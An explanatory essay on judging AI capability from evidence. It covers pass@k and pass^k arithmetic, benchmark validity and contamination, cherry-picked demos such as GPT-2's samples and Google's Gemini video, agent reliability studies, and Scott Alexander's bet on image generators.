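# How to tell real gains in AI capability from impressive output

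## The difference between output, performance and capability

Language models produce text in reply to text, and image generators produce pictures from written descriptions. Both turn out work that looks skilled, but such work does not by itself show that the system is dependably skilled. People who buy, regulate, study or use these systems have to judge that from evidence that is easy to misread, so it helps to distinguish output, performance and capability. An *output* is whatever a system produces on one occasion, such as an essay, a picture or an answer. *Performance* is how a system did on a particular set of tasks under particular conditions. *Capability* is what a system can do dependably across a whole class of tasks, including tasks that are new to it.

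### A correct answer to a sum

Suppose someone asks a system for 47 plus 38 and it returns 85. The output would be the same whether the system memorized that sum from its training text, got it right by luck, or has a working procedure for addition.

Testing a system on more sums helps to separate luck and memory from the ability to add. Luck is the easiest to exclude, because a system that picks blindly among four choices gets one question right a quarter of the time, but ten in a row only about once in a million attempts. Memory is harder to exclude. There are only 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, and a table could hold them all, so even a perfect score on every two-digit sum is compatible with no grasp of addition. Eight-digit numbers can be paired in about eight thousand trillion ways. No training text contains more than a tiny fraction of those pairs, so a system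 that gets a random sample of them right has something more general than recall. That result is still performance on eight-digit sums presented in one particular way. To say that the system can add is to infer that it could also solve longer sums and word problems.

Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction between competence and performance, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They also use addition as an example. They argue that a giant lookup table of sums is not competent, because it fails on new cases, whereas a network with a general method is competent even if its method looks nothing like the one children learn. Capability, as defined above, requires somewhat more than competence,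 because a skill that appears only under ideal conditions is not dependable.

A network can also contain both memorised answers and a general method. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments in which researchers trained small networks to do modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A general method had already formed inside the network while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums. So a wrong answer, like a right one, is weak evidence of whether a network has a general method.

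### What the training yields first

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The training program gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Developers then train the model on narrower material: examples of good answers, people's ratings of replies and, for recent "reasoning" models, problems whose answers a program can check.

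Grammar and tone matter in every sentence of the training text, while any one fact or method of calculation bears on only a few of the predictions, which is probably why models become fluent early. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) compares how successive models continued the words "The meaning of life is". The oldest produced a jumble of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model, wrote grammatical sentences of doubtful meaning ("Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics"). The text became coherent as well only with GPT-3 and GPT-4. The paper distinguishes formal competence, a command of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, the ability to use language to reason and get things done in the world. Formal competence grew dramatically as models were trained on more text. Functional competence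 grew less evenly, and developers turned to more specialised training to raise it. The survey stops at GPT-4, so it cannot measure the gap in current systems, but it does explain why good prose is poor evidence of other abilities.

Many image generators are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise in steps, guided by the user's description. Most of any picture consists of texture, light and colour. The number of spoons on a table affects only a small part of it, and captions on the web seldom mention the number. A network can therefore greatly reduce its error by learning what photographs and paintings generally look like, and its pictures tend to look good well before they match the description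 exactly.

### Why fluency misleads

People who speak fluently about a subject usually know something about it, so listeners treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to extend this habit to machines and assume that a system good at language is also good at thought. They point out that language and thought are separable even in humans. Brain areas that respond to sentences show little activity during arithmetic and logic, and some people who have lost nearly all language to a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

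Even a simple program can lead people to assume there is understanding behind its output. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. It looked for keywords in each sentence, picked the highest-ranked one, and used a template attached to that keyword to split the sentence and fit the pieces into a stock reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" matches a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me", so the program takes the words between them and replies "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it could fall back on a remark with no content. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about basic things without seeming ignorant. When a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist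 says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, ELIZA had only 200 lines of code. The article also retells the best-known story about the program, in which the secretary of its creator, Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone, though she had watched him build it over many months. Such anecdotes gave the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into a program's text, its name, but they are weak evidence of how common the reaction was. The program's small size, at least, can be checked. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report that they found a printout of the nearly complete code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again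 on an emulated computer of the period.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how much an explanation persuades people to accept a language model's answer. High-school graduates were given problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, which were too hard for them to check, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3% of the time, while those who also read a machine-written argument for it accepted it 66.0% of the time. Accuracy in judging the answers rose only about half as much, from 53.8% to 58.3%, where random guessing would get 50%. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

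### False credit and false dismissal

An observer can believe that a system has a capability it lacks (*false credit*) or that it lacks a capability it has (*false dismissal*). Millière and Rathkopf illustrate these errors with two students, one who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves.

Crediting a system with a capability it lacks does the most harm where nobody checks its work. A firm that hands over its contracts or patient records because of a few good outputs will run into failures later, in cases that matter. It may not recognise them, because the wrong answers read as smoothly as the right ones. Dismissing a capability the system does have causes harm that is harder to see. People do work by hand that a machine could do for them, and a safety team that dismisses a dangerous ability after one clumsy test won't guard against it. Because both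 errors do harm, caution is not a general reason to favour either one.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to doubt models' successes. Their best example of a failure that hid competence concerns grammar. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting. A more familiar case is the failure to count the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes this to tokens. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the failure is more like a problem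 of perception than of reasoning.

Excuses of this sort call for care, since someone determined to defend a model could find one for any failure. The grammar case is persuasive because Lampinen removed the supposed obstacle and the model could then do the task. Even a sound excuse about tokens doesn't help a user who needs letters counted.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

Researchers compare systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, rather than single outputs. Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*. The *grader* is whatever is used to judge whether an answer is right. It can be an answer key, a program's tests, a person or another model. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems, and its grader checks whether the final answer matches the key exactly.

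A score on GSM8K measures performance. How much we can infer from it about mathematical reasoning depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as anxiety directly, but it also applies to mathematics tests. When an exam forbids calculators, the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor guide to how a system will handle large, awkward numbers.

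That example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest check so far on whether the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to validity. The team started with 46,114 articles published in the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a small language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a standard set of questions about the ability it was meant to test, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it. The answers involve judgement, and on 46 articles that two reviewers coded separately, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

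Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, so about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most specialists would accept. About half of all the benchmarks (53.4%) came with evidence that they were valid, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 83% on 200 items. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly four points, so the three-point lead could easily be chance.

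Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to test before writing the items, and keep other demands, such as a fussy answer format, from affecting the score. They should sample items that represent the whole range of the task, and state the limits of any material they reuse. They should also plan for contamination (the presence of test items in a model's training data), report uncertainty, study models' errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. Judged by these recommendations, GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but problems arise when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. The review assesses practice and documentation, so it doesn't measure the error in any particular score. It also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

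In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They asked whether tests of the same supposed ability rank the models alike, and whether tests of different abilities rank them differently. Tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" were hard to tell apart. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, matched scores on the reasoning tests more closely than scores on the other bias tests. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or bad reasoning. Desai and colleagues concede that a single general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks. Similar rankings would then show only that models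 good at one thing tend to be good at another, not that the tests measure the same thing.

### Hard tests that stop working

These weaknesses matter more now that hard tests stop being useful so quickly. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues, writing in September 2026, had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the top model scored barely higher than the mid-ranked one. High scores can also become unreliable before a benchmark is saturated. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs from real software projects that developers routinely cited when launching new models. Reported scores for top systems were near 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop using the benchmark, after its own audit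 found faulty tests and signs of contamination. On SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to resist contamination, leading models scored roughly 23% at its release, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older set. Its tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so nobody can say how much of the drop is due to contamination.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they use such cases to reject benchmark scores as evidence against their view. They are right that a score on a compromised test is weaker evidence of capability, but it does not show that the capability is absent. A system that scored 80% on a faulty test may still be good at repairing software, and the 23% on the harder successor also needs an explanation.

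## How many attempts lie behind a demonstration

Most demonstrations involve some selection. Someone runs the system repeatedly and publishes only the best result. How much that result reveals about the system depends on the number of attempts, which a viewer can't work out from the output.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a system gets a task right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, and it fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, which researchers call *pass@k*, is whatever remains:

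pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k attempts succeed is called *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k"), and it is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

A system that is right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, so its makers can usually find a success to show. A viewer who sees only that success can't distinguish the system from one that is right 90% of the time. The better system gets all ten tries right only 35% of the time, but the weaker one does so about once in ten million sets of ten. A presenter who rewords the prompt or adds a hint after each failure can raise the chance of a success above 89%, but that success is then partly the presenter's work.

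The right measure depends on whether anything catches the failures. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes, so pass@k is a reasonable guide to how useful the system is. An airline passenger who asks for a refund gets one attempt, and the airline needs all such attempts to go well.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts, count c successes and estimate from those. The obvious method is to put c/n in place of p, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives values of pass@k that are too low on average. The better method is to consider every possible set of k attempts drawn from the n on record, and to find the share of sets that contain a success. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate is:

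pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With two successes in ten attempts, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The obvious method gives 67%. For pass^k, the estimate is the share of sets in which every attempt succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced that second formula, pass^k, to measure the reliability of agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes orders or bookings, and the grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

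Both numbers are averages over 115 tasks. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the others, its pass^8 would have stayed at 61%. The actual result lies between these, so the model was dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on many others. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o, but an average score can hide the same mixture in any of them.

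### What a run of successes or failures rules out

A system that succeeds in all n trials may still have a failure rate of up to about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n, and setting that chance at 5%, the usual threshold, gives a q of roughly 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to support a claim of 99.9% reliability. The rule is only approximate for short runs (for ten trials the exact limit is 26%, not 30%). It also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the work, so 3,000 successes at one easy task would be little evidence of reliability at other tasks.

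By the same arithmetic, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so a tester who stops there may dismiss an ability that a few more tries would have revealed.

A single success can show that an ability exists if luck, memory and human help can't explain it. A correct proof of an open mathematics problem counts no matter how many attempts failed before it, and a security team should take even one unaided break-in seriously. A single failure can't show that an ability is absent, because another attempt or a better prompt might succeed, but it does refute a claim that a system never fails. Capability also requires dependability, so a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is still far from having it.

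Critics who collect a system's worst mistakes are also selecting examples. A system that answers 95% of questions correctly will get about 50 wrong in a thousand, which is enough to fill an article. A reader who sees only those 50 can't tell whether the system fails 5% of the time or 95%. A selected failure is more useful when other people can reproduce it, because they can then count how often it happens.

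### GPT-2's unicorns and Gemini's video

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was unusually open about how many tries its samples took. In the best-known sample, a person wrote two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story with quotations from an invented biologist. OpenAI labelled the story "machine-written, 10 tries". An article about stolen nuclear material took one try, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 each.

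These labels affect how strong the evidence from each sample is. A model that writes an acceptable piece only 10% of the time has a 93% chance of producing at least one in 25 tries, so the Kennedy speech is compatible with a low success rate. OpenAI also estimated that, in ordinary use, about half of the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, and said that the model could do poorly on technical topics. The labels don't show how many prompts the staff tried and discarded. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that choosing the samples by hand amounted to "meta-cherry-picking", though it believed that the samples were not too unrepresentative.

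For its December 2023 video "Hands-on with Gemini", Google gave its new model still frames from the footage and written prompts, TechCrunch reported. In the video, the model appears to watch a person's hands and chat about what it sees. In one scene, a hand silently makes a series of gestures, and Gemini quickly announces that the game is rock, paper, scissors.

The prompts appeared in *How it's Made*, a companion post on Google's developer blog (Chen, 2023). When Gemini received only the picture of a fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game when it received all three pictures together with the hint "it's a game". For a trick with a ball and three cups, Google's staff first explained the positions in writing and gave two worked examples. Chen admitted that Gemini didn't always get this right and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors, but he gave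 no success rate.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google VP, defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Google had disclosed the shortening, and the video's description linked to Chen's post. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, said that the video illustrated what such experiences "could look like" and that Google made it "to inspire developers" (The Decoder, 2023, *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach*).

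The defence is right about the outputs. Even TechCrunch, which called the video fake, accepted that Gemini appeared to have generated them. But recognising a game from three stills and a hint is easier than recognising it from a moving hand, and the video was evidence only that Gemini could do the easier task. The staging also didn't prove that Gemini needed every hint. Vinyals later showed it putting sketches of planets in order without the original hint about distance from the sun, although his prompt told the model it was an expert on planets.

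### Whether agents have become more reliable

A fuller test is to run the same tasks repeatedly and keep every result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

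Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They calculated twelve measures from the results, grouped under four headings borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering.

| Heading | What the team measured | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar resources | Little improvement |
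| Robustness | How much accuracy survives rewording, tool faults and format changes | Most models cope well with faults and format changes; rewording still hurts many |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures | The match has improved; telling successes from failures has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break set rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

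The main measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the agent's observed success rate on a task. Succeeding four times out of five gives 0.36, and succeeding half the time gives 0. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so the measure is separate from accuracy. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. Yet the most accurate agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures barely better than chance (0.54, where guessing gives 0.5), so a user would struggle to tell which fifth of its work to check.

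Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability (the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

How far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. The top-ranked agent for reliability scores 0.87 and the bottom-ranked one 0.69, a gap that looks small next to their accuracies of 74.6% and 16.7%. Measured by what remains to be fixed, reliability still lags, but by less: the top-ranked agent has about 70% fewer failures than the bottom-ranked one, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is about 58% smaller. Some of the robustness scores were also near their maximum from the start, which left little room for the average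 to rise.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight-line projection of their early results would bring agents to full reliability in three years. They doubt progress will be that fast, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. The article's range of 30% to 75% for consistency is out of date, because the team has since corrected the original formula, which gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed.

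Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from accuracy, because no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. A perfectly accurate agent would not need this separate study, since it would also be perfectly consistent. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, its users can keep that work away from it, which they can't do when its failures are unpredictable. Unpredictable failures matter less where a person reviews the output, as with a coding assistant, than where the agent's action is final.

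The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and tools) for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The team also turned down the randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The measures also leave out some things that matter in deployment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, adds recoverability and governability (whether people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time) for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

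### What a demonstration has to disclose

A demonstration counts as evidence only if its makers disclose how many attempts they made at each task, how they chose among the results, and how many tasks they tried and left out. The last figure is missing from the GPT-2 samples. Makers also have to give the exact inputs, including hints and worked examples, and clearly name the model, which Google's video didn't do. They should disclose any cuts, changes of speed or human help in the demonstration itself, since many viewers will never open the post linked beneath a video.

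Those details are enough to support a claim that a system can do something at least once, but showing that it does so dependably takes repeated runs on a fair sample of tasks, with the failures included. One way to meet that standard is to publish all the outputs. In May 2019 OpenAI announced the release of about 250,000 GPT-2 samples for each model size and setting, so that other researchers could study its ordinary output. Another way is to fix the tasks and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result, as the parties to a bet on image generators did.

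## Image generators tested on prompts agreed in advance

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 that image generators would be able to follow complicated descriptions within three years. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which made attractive pictures but often scrambled the details. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, the lipstick could end up on the astronaut. DALL-E 2 was poor at *compositionality*, which means combining parts as instructed so that each property and relation attaches to the right object. Vitor, the commenter who took the other side of the bet, thought that truly solving this would be as hard as building human-level AI, while Alexander expected ordinary improvements to be enough.

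### Five prompts, ten pictures each

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms of the bet and the later results. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator that either man could access and use it to generate ten pictures for each of five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. A writer known as Gwern would settle any disagreement.

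DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. The table shows how three later generators did. Raters at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, judged the first two, and Gwern judged the third.

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth | Wrong | 0 of 10 pictures right | Right first time |
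| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | Right | 9 of 10 | Right first time |
| Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Raters split evenly | 0 of 10 | Right first time |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox in lipstick | Wrong | 0 of 10 | Right first time |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | Wrong | 2 of 10 | Right first time |
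| Prompts passed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Alexander first claimed victory in September 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Imagen, a Google model, had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Parti, another Google model, got two prompts right within the ten pictures the two men had agreed to allow, but it got a third right only on its eleventh picture, so it didn't pass.

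Readers disputed the claim, and Surge AI had its raters examine Imagen's pictures. Some raters tried to guess the prompt from the picture alone. Nobody who saw the fox mentioned lipstick. The guessers thought the raven's key was a cane or an umbrella, and they described the farmer in the cathedral as a robot with an orange ball. Someone who has read the prompt knows to look for a farmer and, like Alexander, may accept a robot in a small hat as a farmer.

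Guessing the prompt from the picture is too strict a test to settle a bet, because people don't mention everything they see. For instance, no guesser placed the cat in a factory. Surge therefore showed ten raters each picture together with its prompt. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, and seven accepted two others. The raters split five to five on whether a globe on the llama's rear counted as a bell on its tail. None accepted the fox or farmer pictures. Only the cat prompt clearly passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

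When Surge AI repeated the exercise in January 2024, five raters rejected all 50 pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, and passed DALL-E 3 on two prompts. Two of DALL-E 3's fox pictures came close to matching the prompt, so Surge showed them, without the prompt, to people who write image descriptions for a living. They described one fox as floating in front of the astronaut. In the other picture, they saw a tongue or a cherry where the lipstick should have been.

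DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22%. If it had succeeded at that rate on every prompt, it would have had a more than 99% chance of winning the bet. It lost because nine of the 11 correct pictures were of cats in top hats, and it failed all 30 attempts at three other scenes.

By December 2024 Alexander thought Imagen 3 had succeeded on three of the five prompts, but he couldn't reach Surge for a ruling and let the bet run to its end. On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to ChatGPT 4o, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern accepted the basketball as red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint, but the other four prompts were enough to win the bet.

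### What the terms could establish

The terms favored the generator. A system that draws each scene correctly only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.93^10, the pass@k calculation again). Its chance of passing at least three prompts out of five, and so winning, is about 53%. These terms suited the original argument, which was about whether such systems could draw these scenes at all, not how reliably.

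ChatGPT 4o did much more than the terms required, because it got all five pictures right on the first try. A generator with a 7% success rate would do that in about one of every 600,000 sets of five. A generator would need to be right about 55% of the time to have even a 5% chance of doing it. If the reader's account of the tries is complete, the result is good evidence that ChatGPT 4o is dependable on scenes of this difficulty.

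Agreeing on the prompts, the number of tries and the judge in advance also stopped Alexander from winning in 2022 on his own judgment of the pictures. The arrangement still had gaps. Vitor complained that Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models' limits, then announced a victory and withdrawn it, all without consulting him. Alexander admitted this and apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

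### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that image generators had mastered compositionality. His article *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* points out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on variations of them. New prompts of similar difficulty would help test for this, and Alexander replied that 4o passes those as well. Marcus's own article includes an example, in which he asked 4o for a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top, and it drew the scene correctly. Memorizing the five published prompts can't explain that success, although training on many similar prompts might.

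He also objected that a handful of prompts can't establish a general ability, and he found new failures within minutes. One prompt asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. ChatGPT 4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

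Four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, but Marcus found half a dozen such prompts in under an hour, so the weakness was not confined to one prompt. His prompt differs in kind from the five in the bet because it calls for bodies and objects that few training pictures contain, and requires keeping track of which character has what.

Alexander replied that his original post had already conceded the point. He had given 4o a harder prompt, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, and it had made mistakes. He compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't hold it all in mind. He expected the problem to fade once systems could draw in stages and check each stage against the prompt, but admitted he couldn't prove this.

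Some of the older failures have disappeared. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) retests earlier prompts on GPT-4o, which correctly drew a violin without a bridge. ChatGPT had got this wrong three times in November 2024. But GPT-4o still drew a coffee cup full of holes that held its coffee, even after a correction. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus found similar trouble in a later system, which drew an impressive diagram of a bicycle but labelled the rear brake as part of the frame.

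Marcus predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't say how many prompts a tester may try or who decides what counts as a failure, so the prediction will be harder to settle than Alexander's bet.

### Retesting old failures

Marcus and Alexander had already had much the same argument about language models. In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, it completed a sentence about adding one trophy to two with a total of five. In June 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander tried nine of these questions on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar question each time, to check that OpenAI hadn't just patched the published ones. He then tried six failures from an article on GPT-3 by Marcus and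 the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and gave the newer version four and a half out of six. He concluded that such lists mostly consist of failures the next model will fix.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the general weaknesses mattered, not the particular sentences, and that new examples of each weakness were still easy to find. He also passed on Davis's criticism that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, and so couldn't have noticed any that the new model had started to get wrong.

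The same selection can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and gets 50 wrong. If it tries those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, and half of its failures will seem to have been fixed. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the GPT-3 article, he found a much smaller gain than Alexander had, and some answers that had got worse. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly.

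Marcus then offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many. He argued that if each model does better than the last, its remaining errors can't show that the approach is a dead end. He had also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning.

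Both men expected new models to fail less often than old ones but still fail sometimes, so another failure could not settle their dispute. They disagreed about how far the failure rate would fall and whether pattern matching could ever amount to understanding. Answering the first question requires counting every result from a large, fixed set of prompts.

### A grader that rejected correct pictures

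GenEval, which appeared in 2023, became a standard benchmark for image generators. Its 553 prompts ask for one or two everyday objects, sometimes with a colour, a number from two to four, or a position. An object detector trained on ordinary photographs finds the objects in each picture and draws a box around each. A second model identifies colours, and a program compares the boxes to check positions. One weakness is that the program is likely to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two boxes overlap heavily.

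When GenEval was new, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that was still true by collecting 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators. GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, at 44.8%, close to the 42.5% that people gave it. It scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), released in 2025, at 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. People ranked that model first of the eight, but GenEval ranked it third. The most likely explanation is that generators' pictures had changed in ways that GenEval's detector was not trained to handle.

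Many developers now have a language model expand the prompt before the generator receives it. When GenEval's prompts were expanded this way, people accepted 96.7% of Nano Banana's images. The benchmark was therefore saturated, although its own scores suggested much room for improvement.

Developers have continued to report those scores. A results table in *Mage-Flow* (July 2026) gives Nano Banana Pro 0.83, below the openly available FLUX.2-dev at 0.87. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) warns that GenEval's rankings can differ greatly from people's preferences. GenEval scores can also overstate a model's ability. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) identifies 7,000 captioned pictures in one training set that nearly duplicate GenEval's prompt templates, the kind of training Marcus suspected.

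### Harder prompts and newer models

GenEval 2, the replacement from Kamath and colleagues, has 800 prompts with three to ten parts each. A part is an object, a property, a number or a relation, so "three pink pigs" has three. Human judges found that the best generator, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the parts right but got every part right in only 35.8% of prompts.

Most of that gap arises because the chances of getting each part right multiply, though it looks like a failure to combine parts. A generator that got each part right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 38% of such prompts completely right. The results for separate skills are more informative. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. The leading models were also weak at counting and at depicting actions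 such as one animal chasing another.

Kamath and colleagues built an automatic grader for routine use. A vision-language model answers one question about each part of a prompt, and the grader combines the probabilities of the right answers. Its scores match human judgments more closely than those of other automatic graders, but they are higher than the scores people give. It gave Nano Banana 44.6% on whole prompts, while people gave it 31.0%.

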